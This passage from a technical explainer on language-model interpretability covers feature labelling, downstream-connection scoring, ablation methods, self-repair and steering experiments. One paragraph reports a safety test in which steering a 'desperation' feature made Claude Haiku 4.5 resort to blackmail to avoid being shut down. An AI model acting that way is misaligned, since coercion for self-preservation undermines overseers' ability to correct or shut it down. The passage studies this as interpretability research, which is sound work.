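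Output descriptions can also suggest inputs for features that seem dead. The researchers took 1,850 Gemma features with no recorded activations on Neuronpedia and tried up to 1,600 prompts for each, based on tokens and descriptions from the two methods. This activated 62% of the residual-stream features but only 9% of the MLP features. Most successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one token, which is very unlike ordinary text. But one feature that promoted words about games activated on a phrase about "player agency" and "branching narratives".

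Some labelling tools now use both kinds of evidence. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* method gives a language model the text around the strongest activations and the ten tokens with the highest logit weights. For one GPT-2 feature, the promoted tokens were mostly photography terms and the activating text included "A man walks out of a branch of", and the model labelled it "photo captions". Token lists are still a poor way to describe features that have no natural expression in words, such as those that track position in a text.

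### Two features for "green"

Two features can look the same on both kinds of evidence but affect the model differently. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give an example from Anthropic's interpretability team in *Circuits Updates*. They asked a model, "What is the color of grass?", and examined two features that fired on the same word in the question. The features came from similar middle layers of a cross-layer transcoder, the SAE relative used in the arithmetic experiments. Both had top-activating examples about the colour green in code, and the logit lens gave green-related tokens for both.

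Inhibiting feature B changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting feature A left it unchanged. The logit lens couldn't predict this difference because it leaves out the later features through which A and B act.

Goel and colleagues therefore looked at the features that each one influences. They started with the virtual weight $V_{ij}$, the dot product of the vector that feature $i$ writes and the encoder vector of a later feature $j$. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so the calculation adds up the vectors it writes before reaching $j$. A large positive weight means that $i$ tends to activate $j$. However, millions of features share the residual stream, and many pairs that never fire together have large virtual weights by accident.

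To filter out these accidental connections, the researchers used target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which adjusts each virtual weight according to how the features fire on real text:

$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{ij} = V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the two features' activations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. The fraction is the average activation of $i$, with each token weighted by the activation of $j$.

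Suppose feature $i$ has activations of 4, 2, 0 and 0 on four tokens. One later feature has activations of 1, 2, 0 and 1 on the same tokens, and its virtual weight from $i$ is 0.5. The product of the two features' activations averages 2, and the later feature's activation averages 1, so the TWERA is 0.5 × 2 / 1 = 1. Another later feature has a virtual weight of 3 but fires only on the third token, where $i$ is inactive. Its TWERA is zero, so it ranks below the first despite its larger virtual weight.

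The adjustment can also hide real connections. If $i$ completely suppresses $j$, the two never fire together and the score is zero. TWERA leaves out effects that attention carries to other positions.

The two green features had clearly different highest-ranked connections. Feature A led to features for hex colour codes, which use pairs of digits for the amounts of red, green and blue. Feature B led to features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green". This suggested that A should matter for the prompt "What is the hex value of green?" Inhibiting A changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue. The test is convincing because the researchers used the connections to predict a new effect, rather than to explain one they had already seen.

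They found a similar pattern with three features that seemed related to blue. One had connections to colours in general, another to red, green and blue as a group, and the third to naming the colour blue. When asked the colour of a sapphire, the model changed its answer from "blue" to "red" only when they inhibited the third feature.

Goel and colleagues also applied the method to a safety test in which an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. Only the first made the model resort to blackmail when amplified.

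### Predicting which feature matters

To find out whether downstream connections help more generally, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, inhibiting only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be the one that mattered, and varied the information it received. The score was

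$$\frac{\text{rank of the correct feature} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

A score of 0 means the correct feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5. The last column converts the scores to an average place in a group of four.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank | Average place among four |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 | 2.37 |
| Top-activating examples and logit lens | 0.446 | 2.34 |
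| Top-activating examples and downstream features | 0.381 | 2.14 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.07 |
| Random ranking | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Downstream features improved the ranking much more than the logit lens did, but the gain was modest. Even with all three kinds of information, the correct feature would come second on average in a group of four. The researchers had chosen features with similar examples and token lists, so it isn't surprising that the examples and token lists alone did little better than chance. They might work better on features that don't look alike. The test was also small, with only ten groups, although the researchers repeated each ranking with the candidates in different orders.

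## Removing a neuron or a feature direction

Token lists and connection weights predict how a unit affects the output, while ablation measures the effect directly, including the responses of later layers. There are several ways to remove a unit's contribution, and they can give different results for the same unit on the same text.

### Subtraction, replacement and projection

Setting a neuron to zero is the simplest case. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and value vector $v_i$, the MLP layer's output changes from $y$ to

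$$y' = y - a_i v_i$$

For a feature with activation $f$ and a direction $d$ of length 1, the equivalent is to subtract the feature's contribution from the activation vector $h$:

$$h' = h - f d$$

A researcher can also replace the feature's activation with some other value $r$:

$$h' = h + (r - f)\, d$$

Mean ablation sets $r$ to the feature's average activation over a set of texts, while resample ablation sets it to the feature's activation on another input.

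Projection ignores $f$ and removes everything that lies along the direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\, d$$

Suppose $h$ is (3, 1), $d$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $f$ is 2. The component of $h$ along $d$ is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

| Method | Calculation | Result | Component left along $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | (3, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) | (1.8, −0.6) | 0.6 |
| Mean ablation, with a mean of 0.5 | (3, 1) − 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) | (2.1, −0.2) | 1.1 |
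| Projection | (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 |

The feature accounts for only 2 of the original 2.6. The other 0.6 could come from features whose directions overlap with $d$, from the autoencoder's bias or from the reconstruction error. Subtraction leaves the 0.6 in place and so tests the feature as the autoencoder defines it, while projection removes it too and tests the whole direction.

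The two methods differ most on tokens where the feature is inactive. Subtraction changes nothing there, but projection still removes any component along $d$, including parts of other features. Subtraction can also overshoot. If $h$ had a component of only 1.5 along $d$, subtracting 2 would leave −0.5.

For a neuron, subtraction and projection give the same result inside the MLP layer, because each neuron has its own axis there. Projecting the neuron's value vector out of the residual stream is a much stronger intervention, because it also deletes whatever the earlier layers and the other neurons added along that vector.

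### Choosing a replacement value

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice because it isn't inherently neutral for a model. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on every token. It carries no information about the text, but later layers have adapted to the constant vector it adds, so setting it to zero could do a lot of damage. Mean ablation would change nothing, which is the right result for testing whether the neuron's response to the text matters.

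*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes shrinking a model by keeping only the attention heads and MLP layers that matter for one task. To maintain good performance, the researchers had to keep more components when they replaced the other components' outputs with zeros than when they replaced them with averages.

Zero is a natural replacement value when ablating a sparse feature, because the feature is already at zero on most tokens. Mean ablation adds some of the feature to those tokens. If a feature fires on one token in a thousand, with an average activation of 5 when it does, its overall mean is 0.005 and the addition is negligible. If it fires on half of all tokens at the same average activation, the mean is 2.5, and mean ablation substantially activates the feature on tokens where it was off.

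*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes two versions of resample ablation. Marginal resampling gives a feature a random value from its own distribution at every token, while support-preserving resampling changes the feature only where it fires. The paper ranked features by the effect of these ablations and measured how reproducible the top 50 were. For GPT-2 with marginal resampling, reproducibility was only 4%. Removing one dominant direction from the activations before training the autoencoder raised it to 77.5%. That direction was closely tied to massive activations, which are extremely large values that occur on a few tokens. A ranking of features by importance can therefore depend heavily on how the autoencoder handles a few unusual tokens.

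*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) separates two reasons an ablation can increase a model's loss. The model loses the information the component carried, and the replacement value may also mislead it, which the paper calls "spoofing". Optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the constant that gives the lowest loss. Suppose zero ablation raises the loss by 0.5 and the best constant raises it by 0.2. Neither constant carries any information about the input, so the difference of 0.3 must come from spoofing. Some of the remaining 0.2 may also come from spoofing, because even the best constant can mislead the model.

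### Comparing the right two runs

Some experiments replace $h$ with the autoencoder's reconstruction and then remove a feature from the reconstruction. The result should be compared with the full reconstruction, not with $h$.

Suppose the reconstruction of $h$ = (3, 1) is (2.8, 0.9). Subtracting the feature's contribution, (1.2, 1.6), from the reconstruction leaves (1.6, −0.7). This result differs from $h$ by (−1.4, −1.7), which is more than the feature's contribution because losing the reconstruction error adds (−0.2, −0.1). It differs from the full reconstruction by (−1.2, −1.6), which comes only from removing the feature.

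Alternatively, the researcher can add the reconstruction error back to the ablated vector and compare the resulting run with the original. This gives (1.6, −0.7) + (0.2, 0.1) = (1.8, −0.6), the same as subtracting the feature from $h$. Both comparisons isolate one feature, but they may give different results because the later layers start from different vectors.

A small reconstruction error can have a large effect on the output. In experiments on GPT-2 Small, Daniel (2024) confirmed an earlier finding that replacing an activation vector with its reconstruction changes the model's predictions much more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. If a feature's own effect is small, comparing the run without the feature to the original model, instead of to a run with the full reconstruction, could hide that effect completely.

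Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, correct for this at the output. They measure the difference between two sets of next-token probabilities, $p$ and $q$, by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. For the trained features, replacing the model's activations with the sparse version gave an average divergence of 0.048 from the original predictions. Removing between one and eight of the most active features added another 0.216, and only this increase is reported as the effect of the ablation.

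### Shading tokens by the change in log-probability

A researcher can display an ablation's effect as a heatmap:

1. Run the model on a passage and record the log-probability it gives to each actual token, based on the text before it.
2. Repeat the run with the unit removed at every position.
3. For each token $x_t$, calculate the change:

$$\Delta_t = \log p_{\text{ablated}}(x_t) - \log p_{\text{normal}}(x_t)$$

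4. Shade the tokens with one colour for negative changes and another for positive ones.

A negative change means the unit was helping the model predict the token. If the probability falls from 20% to 10%, for example, the change is −0.69. The shading usually appears to the right of the unit's activation, because the model predicts each token from the one before. Attention can also carry the effect to much later tokens.

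Riggs used this method on a feature that fires in title case, where most words begin with a capital letter. Removing the feature lowered the log-probability of " Of" by 4, which divides its probability by about 55. The effect also appeared in other title-case text. This effect was much easier to interpret than that of removing the dollar-sign feature, and it fits what activates the feature, since " Of" with a capital is rare outside titles. However, Riggs hadn't yet compared the result with a baseline, such as removing an equally large contribution from a different feature. The ablation also can't show whether the feature represents the title as a whole or just the capital letter on the current word.

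A large change in log-probability may matter little if the model was already unlikely to produce the token. For example, dividing a probability of 0.01% by 55 lowers the log-probability by about 4. Averaging over all tokens can instead make a feature's effect look too small. If a feature fires on one token in a thousand and lowers the next token's log-probability by 0.5, the average change is only 0.0005. Averaging over only the tokens where the feature fires, and checking the rest separately, is more informative.

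### Selective units in image classifiers

Single-unit ablation became controversial when it seemed to show that the most interpretable units were unimportant. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They measured how strongly each unit favoured one class:

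$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activation for all other classes. A unit with averages of 9 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.8.

They then fixed each unit at zero and measured the increase in loss on test images. In the digit network, selectivity had almost no correlation with importance (0.095). In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

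Morcos and colleagues set units to zero because setting them to their averages did more damage in the CIFAR-10 networks. For whole components of language models, zeroing usually does more damage than averaging. The results probably differ because the CIFAR-10 units pass through a ReLU, so they are often zero and may rarely be near their average.

As more units were removed in random order, networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalised best were more robust to these removals than the five that generalised worst. Networks that generalise well therefore seem to rely less on any single unit, which makes single-unit ablation less informative about them.

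*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argues that overall performance is the wrong measure for a specialised unit. If removing a unit cuts accuracy on one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 80% to 30%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. When the researchers measured each class separately, they found units that mattered for particular classes. They repeated the test with random directions, produced by rotating the activation space, and found these less specialised than the units. The units' advantage over random directions was small when measured by overall accuracy.

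Redundancy may also explain the weak correlations. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a study that confirmed Morcos and colleagues' results for single units but found that selectivity seemed beneficial when many units were removed together. The paper also notes that ablation shows only whether a trained network uses a selective unit, not whether the network needed to learn selective units.

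### A neuron for French text

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of ablation in language models separately for each kind of text. They averaged each neuron's activation over sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings and looked for single neurons that could identify the language. One neuron fired almost only on French.

They then set the neuron's activation to zero on every token and compared the model's loss with its normal loss. In a model with 70 million parameters, removing one such neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and barely changed the loss on other text. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%.

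The larger model has about 44 times as many neurons, so a single neuron may contribute less to its processing of French. Other neurons may also carry the same information. The ablation can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't show that the larger model makes less use of the information that a text is French.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons help distinguish the different uses of a token. In one model, for example, a neuron fired on the keyword "return" only in code written in Go. They also warn against assuming that a neuron has only one meaning. The French neuron also fired on French names in text in other languages, and a random sample of text could easily miss a rare second use like this.

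### Neurons that act through the final normalisation

Some neurons change how confident the model is without favouring any particular tokens. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied six of these "entropy neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2 Small in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The neurons have unusually long output vectors, but these point almost entirely in directions that the output matrix shrinks almost to zero, so the logit lens shows very little.

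These neurons affect the output through the final normalisation. They add a long vector to the residual stream in a direction that has little or no direct effect on the logits. This makes the stream larger, so dividing by its size shrinks everything else in it. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with logits of 4 and 2. If a neuron doubles the size of the stream, the logits become 2 and 1, and the first token's probability falls from 88% to 73%.

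To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues used mean ablation. If $x$ is the final residual stream, $n_i$ the neuron's activation, $\bar{n}_i$ its mean and $w_i$ its output vector, the new stream is

$$x' = x + (\bar{n}_i - n_i)\, w_i$$

They calculated the change in loss in two ways. For the total effect, they let the normalisation recalculate the size of the stream, and for the direct effect, they kept the size from the original run. Over 25,600 tokens, the two effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and the direct effect was sometimes only a small fraction of it.

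One of these neurons is especially active on repeated text, where the next token is easy to predict. The researchers took 100 sequences of 100 tokens and repeated each one. On the second copy, they capped the neuron's activation at its average on the first. This lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less confident. When they disabled three attention heads that detect repetition, the neuron's activation fell close to its level on the first copy.

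This reduced confidence slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents a very large loss when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, the model incorrectly assigned a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron limited the loss. Removing the neuron therefore improves some predictions and worsens others. Because these changes could average to nearly zero, Stolfo and colleagues averaged their absolute values.

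Entropy neurons also occur in several other models with up to 7 billion parameters. Other neurons, called "token frequency neurons", change the model's confidence directly by raising or lowering each token's logit according to how common the token is.

### Why a null result is weak evidence

If removing a unit has little effect, other parts of the model may have compensated. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer on prompts that ask for facts, another layer often made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units and could teach a model to keep backups.

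*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended this to ordinary text and to single attention heads. Self-repair occurred in many later layers of several models, but it was imperfect and noisy. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) summarises the earlier paper as attributing self-repair partly to the final normalisation and partly to a small number of neurons. Removing a vector can make the residual stream smaller, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains.

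Self-repair need not involve a backup that switches on after the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that some apparent repair comes from counterweights, components that already oppose the removed one in the normal model. Suppose a unit adds 3 to a token's logit, and consider two possible later components:

| Later component | Normal run | Unit removed | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
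| Backup | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 | −1 |
| Counterweight | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −1 |

The logit falls by 1 in both cases, although the unit's direct contribution was 3. The backup becomes active only when the unit is removed, whereas the counterweight stops subtracting because the output it was offsetting is gone. The paper's evidence comes from a well-studied task, completing a sentence with the right person's name. All seven heads that followed the paper's predicted pattern were counterweights. McGrath and colleagues had found something similar in late MLP layers, which reduce the score of the model's most likely token.

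Other units may also already share the removed unit's role, as with the overlapping rules in Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic knock-outs and the several Arabic features in Bricken's model. Autoencoders can also divide the same information into different features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares the effect of removing a feature with that of removing its counterpart in an autoencoder trained from a different random seed. It also tries combinations of up to eight features, because one feature may correspond to several in the other autoencoder. Removing a feature could have a small effect simply because its autoencoder split a larger feature into parts.

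To find hidden backups, a researcher can remove the main components and then test the others again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this approach to find components that seem weak in the intact model but become important once the main ones are gone. A unit's measured importance depends on which other components are still in place, so no single score holds under every intervention.

Most of this evidence concerns attention heads and whole layers. It is less clear how strongly models compensate for the loss of a single neuron or SAE feature, whose contribution is usually much smaller.

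### Why a large effect can mislead

A large effect may mean that the ablation produced activations the model never encounters. If a researcher removes the main Arabic feature from an Arabic passage, the other Arabic features remain active. Later layers may never have received this combination during training, so their response may have little to do with the feature's normal role. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* makes the same point about replacing a component's activation with a single value, such as zero or its mean. The size of the change can vary greatly between inputs, and some changes move the component outside its normal range.

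One check is to compare the ablation with another change of the same size, but the choice of comparison matters. Daniel moved the activations in one layer of GPT-2 Small in various directions, on about 2 million tokens. Some directions led from the original activation towards another one, so each step also subtracted part of the original. The others were the difference between two unrelated activations. Over the same distance, the first kind changed the output more. An ablation also subtracts part of the original activation, so comparing it with a random addition will tend to make the feature seem unusually important.

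Comparisons with random vectors also depend on how those vectors are chosen. Daniel found that adding features that were inactive in the passage always had more effect than adding vectors with completely random directions. But real activations vary much more along some directions than others. When the random vectors matched this pattern, they sometimes had more effect than the features and sometimes less, depending on the autoencoder.

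A fairer control is to remove other features that are active at the same time and about as strongly. Kaneko and colleagues found that removing the most active features still changed the output more than removing these matched features.

### Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis

The effect of even a well-controlled ablation may not generalise from one passage to another. Subtracting a feature always changes the activation vector along the same line, but the later layers can respond differently in each context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measures whether removing the same feature has the same effect each time.

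Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), has four steps:

1. Take a prompt on which the feature is active, and replace the activation vector at the chosen token with the autoencoder's reconstruction.
2. Repeat the run with the feature's activation set to zero in the reconstruction.
3. Subtract the first run's logits from the second's.
4. Repeat this for up to 64 prompts.

Each prompt gives a vector with one number for every token in the vocabulary. A positive number means removing the feature raised the token's logit, so the feature had been lowering it. The vectors from all the prompts form a cloud, and its shape shows how consistent the feature's effect is. Hoang and colleagues scale every vector to length 1, so the shape depends only on the direction of the effects. They report variation in strength separately.

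The most consistent shape is a directed ray, in which all the effects point roughly the same way. The test is the average cosine similarity between pairs of the $n$ scaled vectors $v_i$, which must be at least 0.8:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

$C$ can be low even when the effects follow a simple pattern. If 32 effects point one way and 32 point exactly the opposite way, $C$ is about −0.02, almost the same as for 64 unrelated directions. FEGA therefore tries several shapes in order and uses the first one that fits.

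| Shape | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Directed ray | average similarity of at least 0.8 |
| Axis | one line captures at least 80% of the cloud, with at least 15% of prompts on each side |
| Mixture | two to four groups of prompts, each with its own consistent direction |
| Low-dimensional subspace | two, three, four or eight dimensions capture at least 90% of the cloud |
| Low-dimensional variation | two to four dimensions capture at least 80% of what remains after removing the average direction |

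If none of these fits, FEGA checks for weaker evidence of a simple shape, then for evidence that the effects are diffuse (spread over many dimensions). FEGA labels a cloud that meets none of the criteria "undefined". It doesn't classify features with fewer than eight measurable effects.

Hoang and colleagues applied the method to the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, using a ReLU, a TopK and a Matryoshka autoencoder, each with about 65,000 features. The Matryoshka autoencoder is trained so that smaller subsets of its features can also rebuild the activations.

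The study compared two groups of features. One group, value-like features, relates to fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. These were selected with a test for the features needed to change the country a model gives for a city without changing other facts, such as the city's language or continent.

Pointer-like features support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. The researchers looked for these in four tasks:

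- copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a random sequence
- giving the label that the prompt assigns to certain words
- completing rules about invented words, such as "Every storpist is a stopin"
- translating a word after seeing a few examples

The translation task is a mixed case because it also requires knowing the words. A feature counted as pointer-like only if it was active on at least 90% of a task's prompts and met a similar requirement for different versions of the task.

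The model's answers depend on the pointer-like features. The researchers removed all the pointer-like features selected for a task at once, added the reconstruction error back, and tested the model on prompts it normally answers correctly. Removing nine TopK features cut accuracy on the labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine control features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The selected features had a larger effect than the controls for all four tasks and all three autoencoders, although the difference was sometimes small. For copying with the ReLU autoencoder, accuracy was 95.7% after removing the selected features and 98.3% after removing the controls.

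Despite this, very few features had a consistent effect on the logits. The table combines all the low-dimensional shapes, including the weaker cases.

| Shape of the effects | Value-like, ReLU (7,715 features) | Value-like, TopK (1,167) | Value-like, Matryoshka (1,750) | Pointer-like, all three (239) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed ray | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Axis or mixture | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
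| Low-dimensional | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% | 1.3% |
| Diffuse | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| Undefined | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% | 66.5% |

The pointer-like results make sense because a feature can play the same role in two prompts while affecting different words. A feature that helps to copy words will support "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so removing it lowers different logits each time. The effect of removing a value-like feature, such as one for France, may depend on whether the sentence calls for a country, a language or something else, which would produce a few related directions instead of one.

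The difference between the two groups is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers selected the groups in different ways, and the pointer-like total counts a feature once for each task in which it appears. The value-like figures leave out 40% to 59% of the selected features, depending on the autoencoder, because those features had too few measurable effects.

The eight-dimensional test can also be unreliable for features with few prompts. Eight vectors can't span more than eight dimensions, so a feature with only eight prompts can pass the test even if its effects are unrelated. This could inflate the share of value-like features counted as low-dimensional, because they are active on fewer prompts than the pointer-like ones.

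The finding that directed rays are rare is stronger, because it holds for both groups and all three autoencoders. But it comes from one layer of one fairly small model and covers only next-token logits. Hoang and colleagues note that a feature with diffuse effects on the logits may have a much simpler effect on the layers immediately after it, which they could test by repeating the analysis layer by layer.

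## Steering a direction at different strengths

To steer a model, the researcher adds a multiple of a unit's direction to the activations, or fixes the unit's activation at a chosen value, and reads what the model writes. This shows what the direction can cause, even in text where the unit is normally silent, whereas removing the unit shows only what it contributes where it is already active.

In an early example from 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a recurrent network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. They could make the network generate positive or negative reviews by fixing that unit's value.

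The best-known example of steering an SAE feature is a 2024 experiment by Templeton and colleagues, who found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed it at ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge. They had labelled the feature using only text on which it fires, so steering it in an unrelated conversation was a new test of the label.

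They also steered a feature that fires on errors in code. At a high value, the model predicted an error message for code that had no bug. At a large negative value, which the feature can never reach by itself, the model predicted what some faulty code would have printed without the bug.

### Adding and clamping

There are two main ways to steer. For a direction $d$ of length 1, a researcher can add the same amount $c$ at every token:

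$$h' = h + c\,d$$

Researchers can also clamp the feature, which means replacing its activation $f$ with a fixed value $r$, as in mean ablation but usually with a much larger $r$. Clamping to 10 is the same as adding 10 where the feature is inactive ($f = 0$), but it adds less where the feature is already active.

*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) describes another version of clamping, which sets the whole component of $h$ along $d$ to a chosen value, instead of the encoder's activation. This gives a different result from clamping the activation in the earlier example, where $h$ is (3, 1), $d$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $f$ is 2.

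| Method | Calculation | Result | Component along $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 10 | (3, 1) + 10 × (0.6, 0.8) | (9, 9) | 12.6 |
| Clamping the activation to 10 | (3, 1) + 8 × (0.6, 0.8) | (7.8, 7.4) | 10.6 |
| Fixing the component at 10 | (3, 1) + 7.4 × (0.6, 0.8) | (7.44, 6.92) | 10 |

### Choosing the strength

How strong a coefficient of 10 is depends on the size of the activations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the average length of the residual-stream vector at the layer they steered. It was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. A coefficient of 10 is therefore 29% of the average length in Llama but less than 1% in Qwen. They used coefficients of up to 1,000 in Qwen, 400 in Gemma and 10 in Llama.

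The average length is only a rough guide because length varies between tokens. In Qwen, the average was about 840 for generated tokens, so a coefficient of 1,000 adds a vector longer than the average original vector.

Other researchers, including Templeton's group, express the steering strength as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation. This shows when the feature is outside its normal range, but not how large the change is compared with the rest of the residual stream.

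Features also differ in how much steering they need. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that, in a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the features tested at layer 20 and 46% of those tested at layer 36 did not respond at any strength in the range. If a feature has no effect at one strength, that strength may be too low.

### The "AI self-disclaimer" feature

Researchers often check a label by steering the feature alone, at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen treat this test as one cell in a "steering grid". The columns are different strengths, and the rows are the feature alone, several features together, and random directions that change the activations by a similar amount.

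The experiment began with the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, which tends to use a narrow philosophical vocabulary when asked questions such as "what fascinates you?" The researchers looked for features more active on these answers than on others. One was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because its top examples often began with statements like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions".

The researchers added this feature's direction at five strengths while the model answered eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?" At each strength, they collected 12 answers to each question, for a total of 96.

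| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers that failed the standard coherence check | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Variety of words, relative to unsteered answers | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Intact answers | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

Steering the feature in either direction made disclaimers rarer. If the label described the feature's effect, amplifying the feature should not have done this. At +500, the model often replaced disclaimers with contemplative statements such as "I ponder on the nature of thought and the implications of self-examination".

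However, most of the answers at +500 were damaged, and the standard check didn't detect this. That check fails an answer only if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row, or contains a run of 21 identical characters, so an answer that keeps reusing the same phrases can pass. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore also calculated the ratio of different words to total words in each answer. They counted an answer as intact if this ratio was high enough and no five-word sequence appeared twice. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 passed. None passed at +1000, so the absence of disclaimers there is little evidence about the feature.

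The original label may also have been poor. The researchers gave the feature's four top-activating answers to two language models without saying where they came from. Both models described the theme as introspective self-reflection, although half of the answers opened with disclaimers. This description is much closer to the contemplative voice than the original label is, so some of the mismatch probably comes from the label rather than from a change in the direction's effect at higher strengths.

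Steering a similar feature in Gemma-2 2B gave a cleaner result. At a coefficient of −200, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, while the share written mainly as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. The words were as varied as in unsteered text, and 88.9% of the answers were intact. Suppressing a disclaimer feature would be expected to reduce disclaimers, but the label gives no reason to expect the model to start calling itself "we".

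Amplifying another Qwen feature, labelled as humans creating art, raised the share of answers with philosophical words from 50% to 98.6% at +500, and the share stayed high at +1000. For a Qwen feature labelled as metaphysical questions, the share fell to 1.4% at +1000. At that strength, 88.9% of the answers failed even the standard check, so the low share is not evidence of a switch to a different style like the one seen with the disclaimer feature.

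The researchers then screened 50 Qwen features for similar switches. Their rule flagged one, whose answers were words and punctuation repeated with commas in between. To exclude nonsense, the rule required the new text to be fairly predictable to the unsteered model, but this favoured repetitive text because repeated phrases are easier to predict than a new style. The screen would also have missed the original disclaimer feature, so we don't know how common these switches are.

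### Suppressing three features together

The next experiment used the disclaimer feature and two others, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". When the researchers suppressed any one of them with a coefficient of −500, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup or explain how to change a tyre. When they suppressed all three at once, some answers kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes, such as "Vc. 100+" in place of a quantity.

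This comparison isn't quite fair, because three directions added together make a longer vector. The three features are nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24, so the length of their sum is

$$\sqrt{3 + 2(-0.02 + 0.11 + 0.24)} \approx 1.91$$

Suppressing all three features at −500 therefore makes a change of about 955, almost as large as suppressing one feature at −1000. The table compares changes of roughly this size on six prompts, three of which were unrelated to introspection.

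| Directions | Coefficient | Answers with placeholder codes | Answers that failed the standard check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three features together | −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% |
| The philosophy feature alone | −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% |
| 50 random directions | −1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% |
| Five other sets of three features | −500 | 0 of 360 | 8.3% to 54.2%, depending on the set |

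The placeholder codes were far more common with the three features than with random directions, so the size of the change can't explain them. The gap may be larger than measured, since at least three of the six cases from random directions were ordinary abbreviations or comments in brackets, such as "fiscal year (FY)". The difference between the three features and the philosophy feature alone is less certain, because the margins of error overlap slightly.

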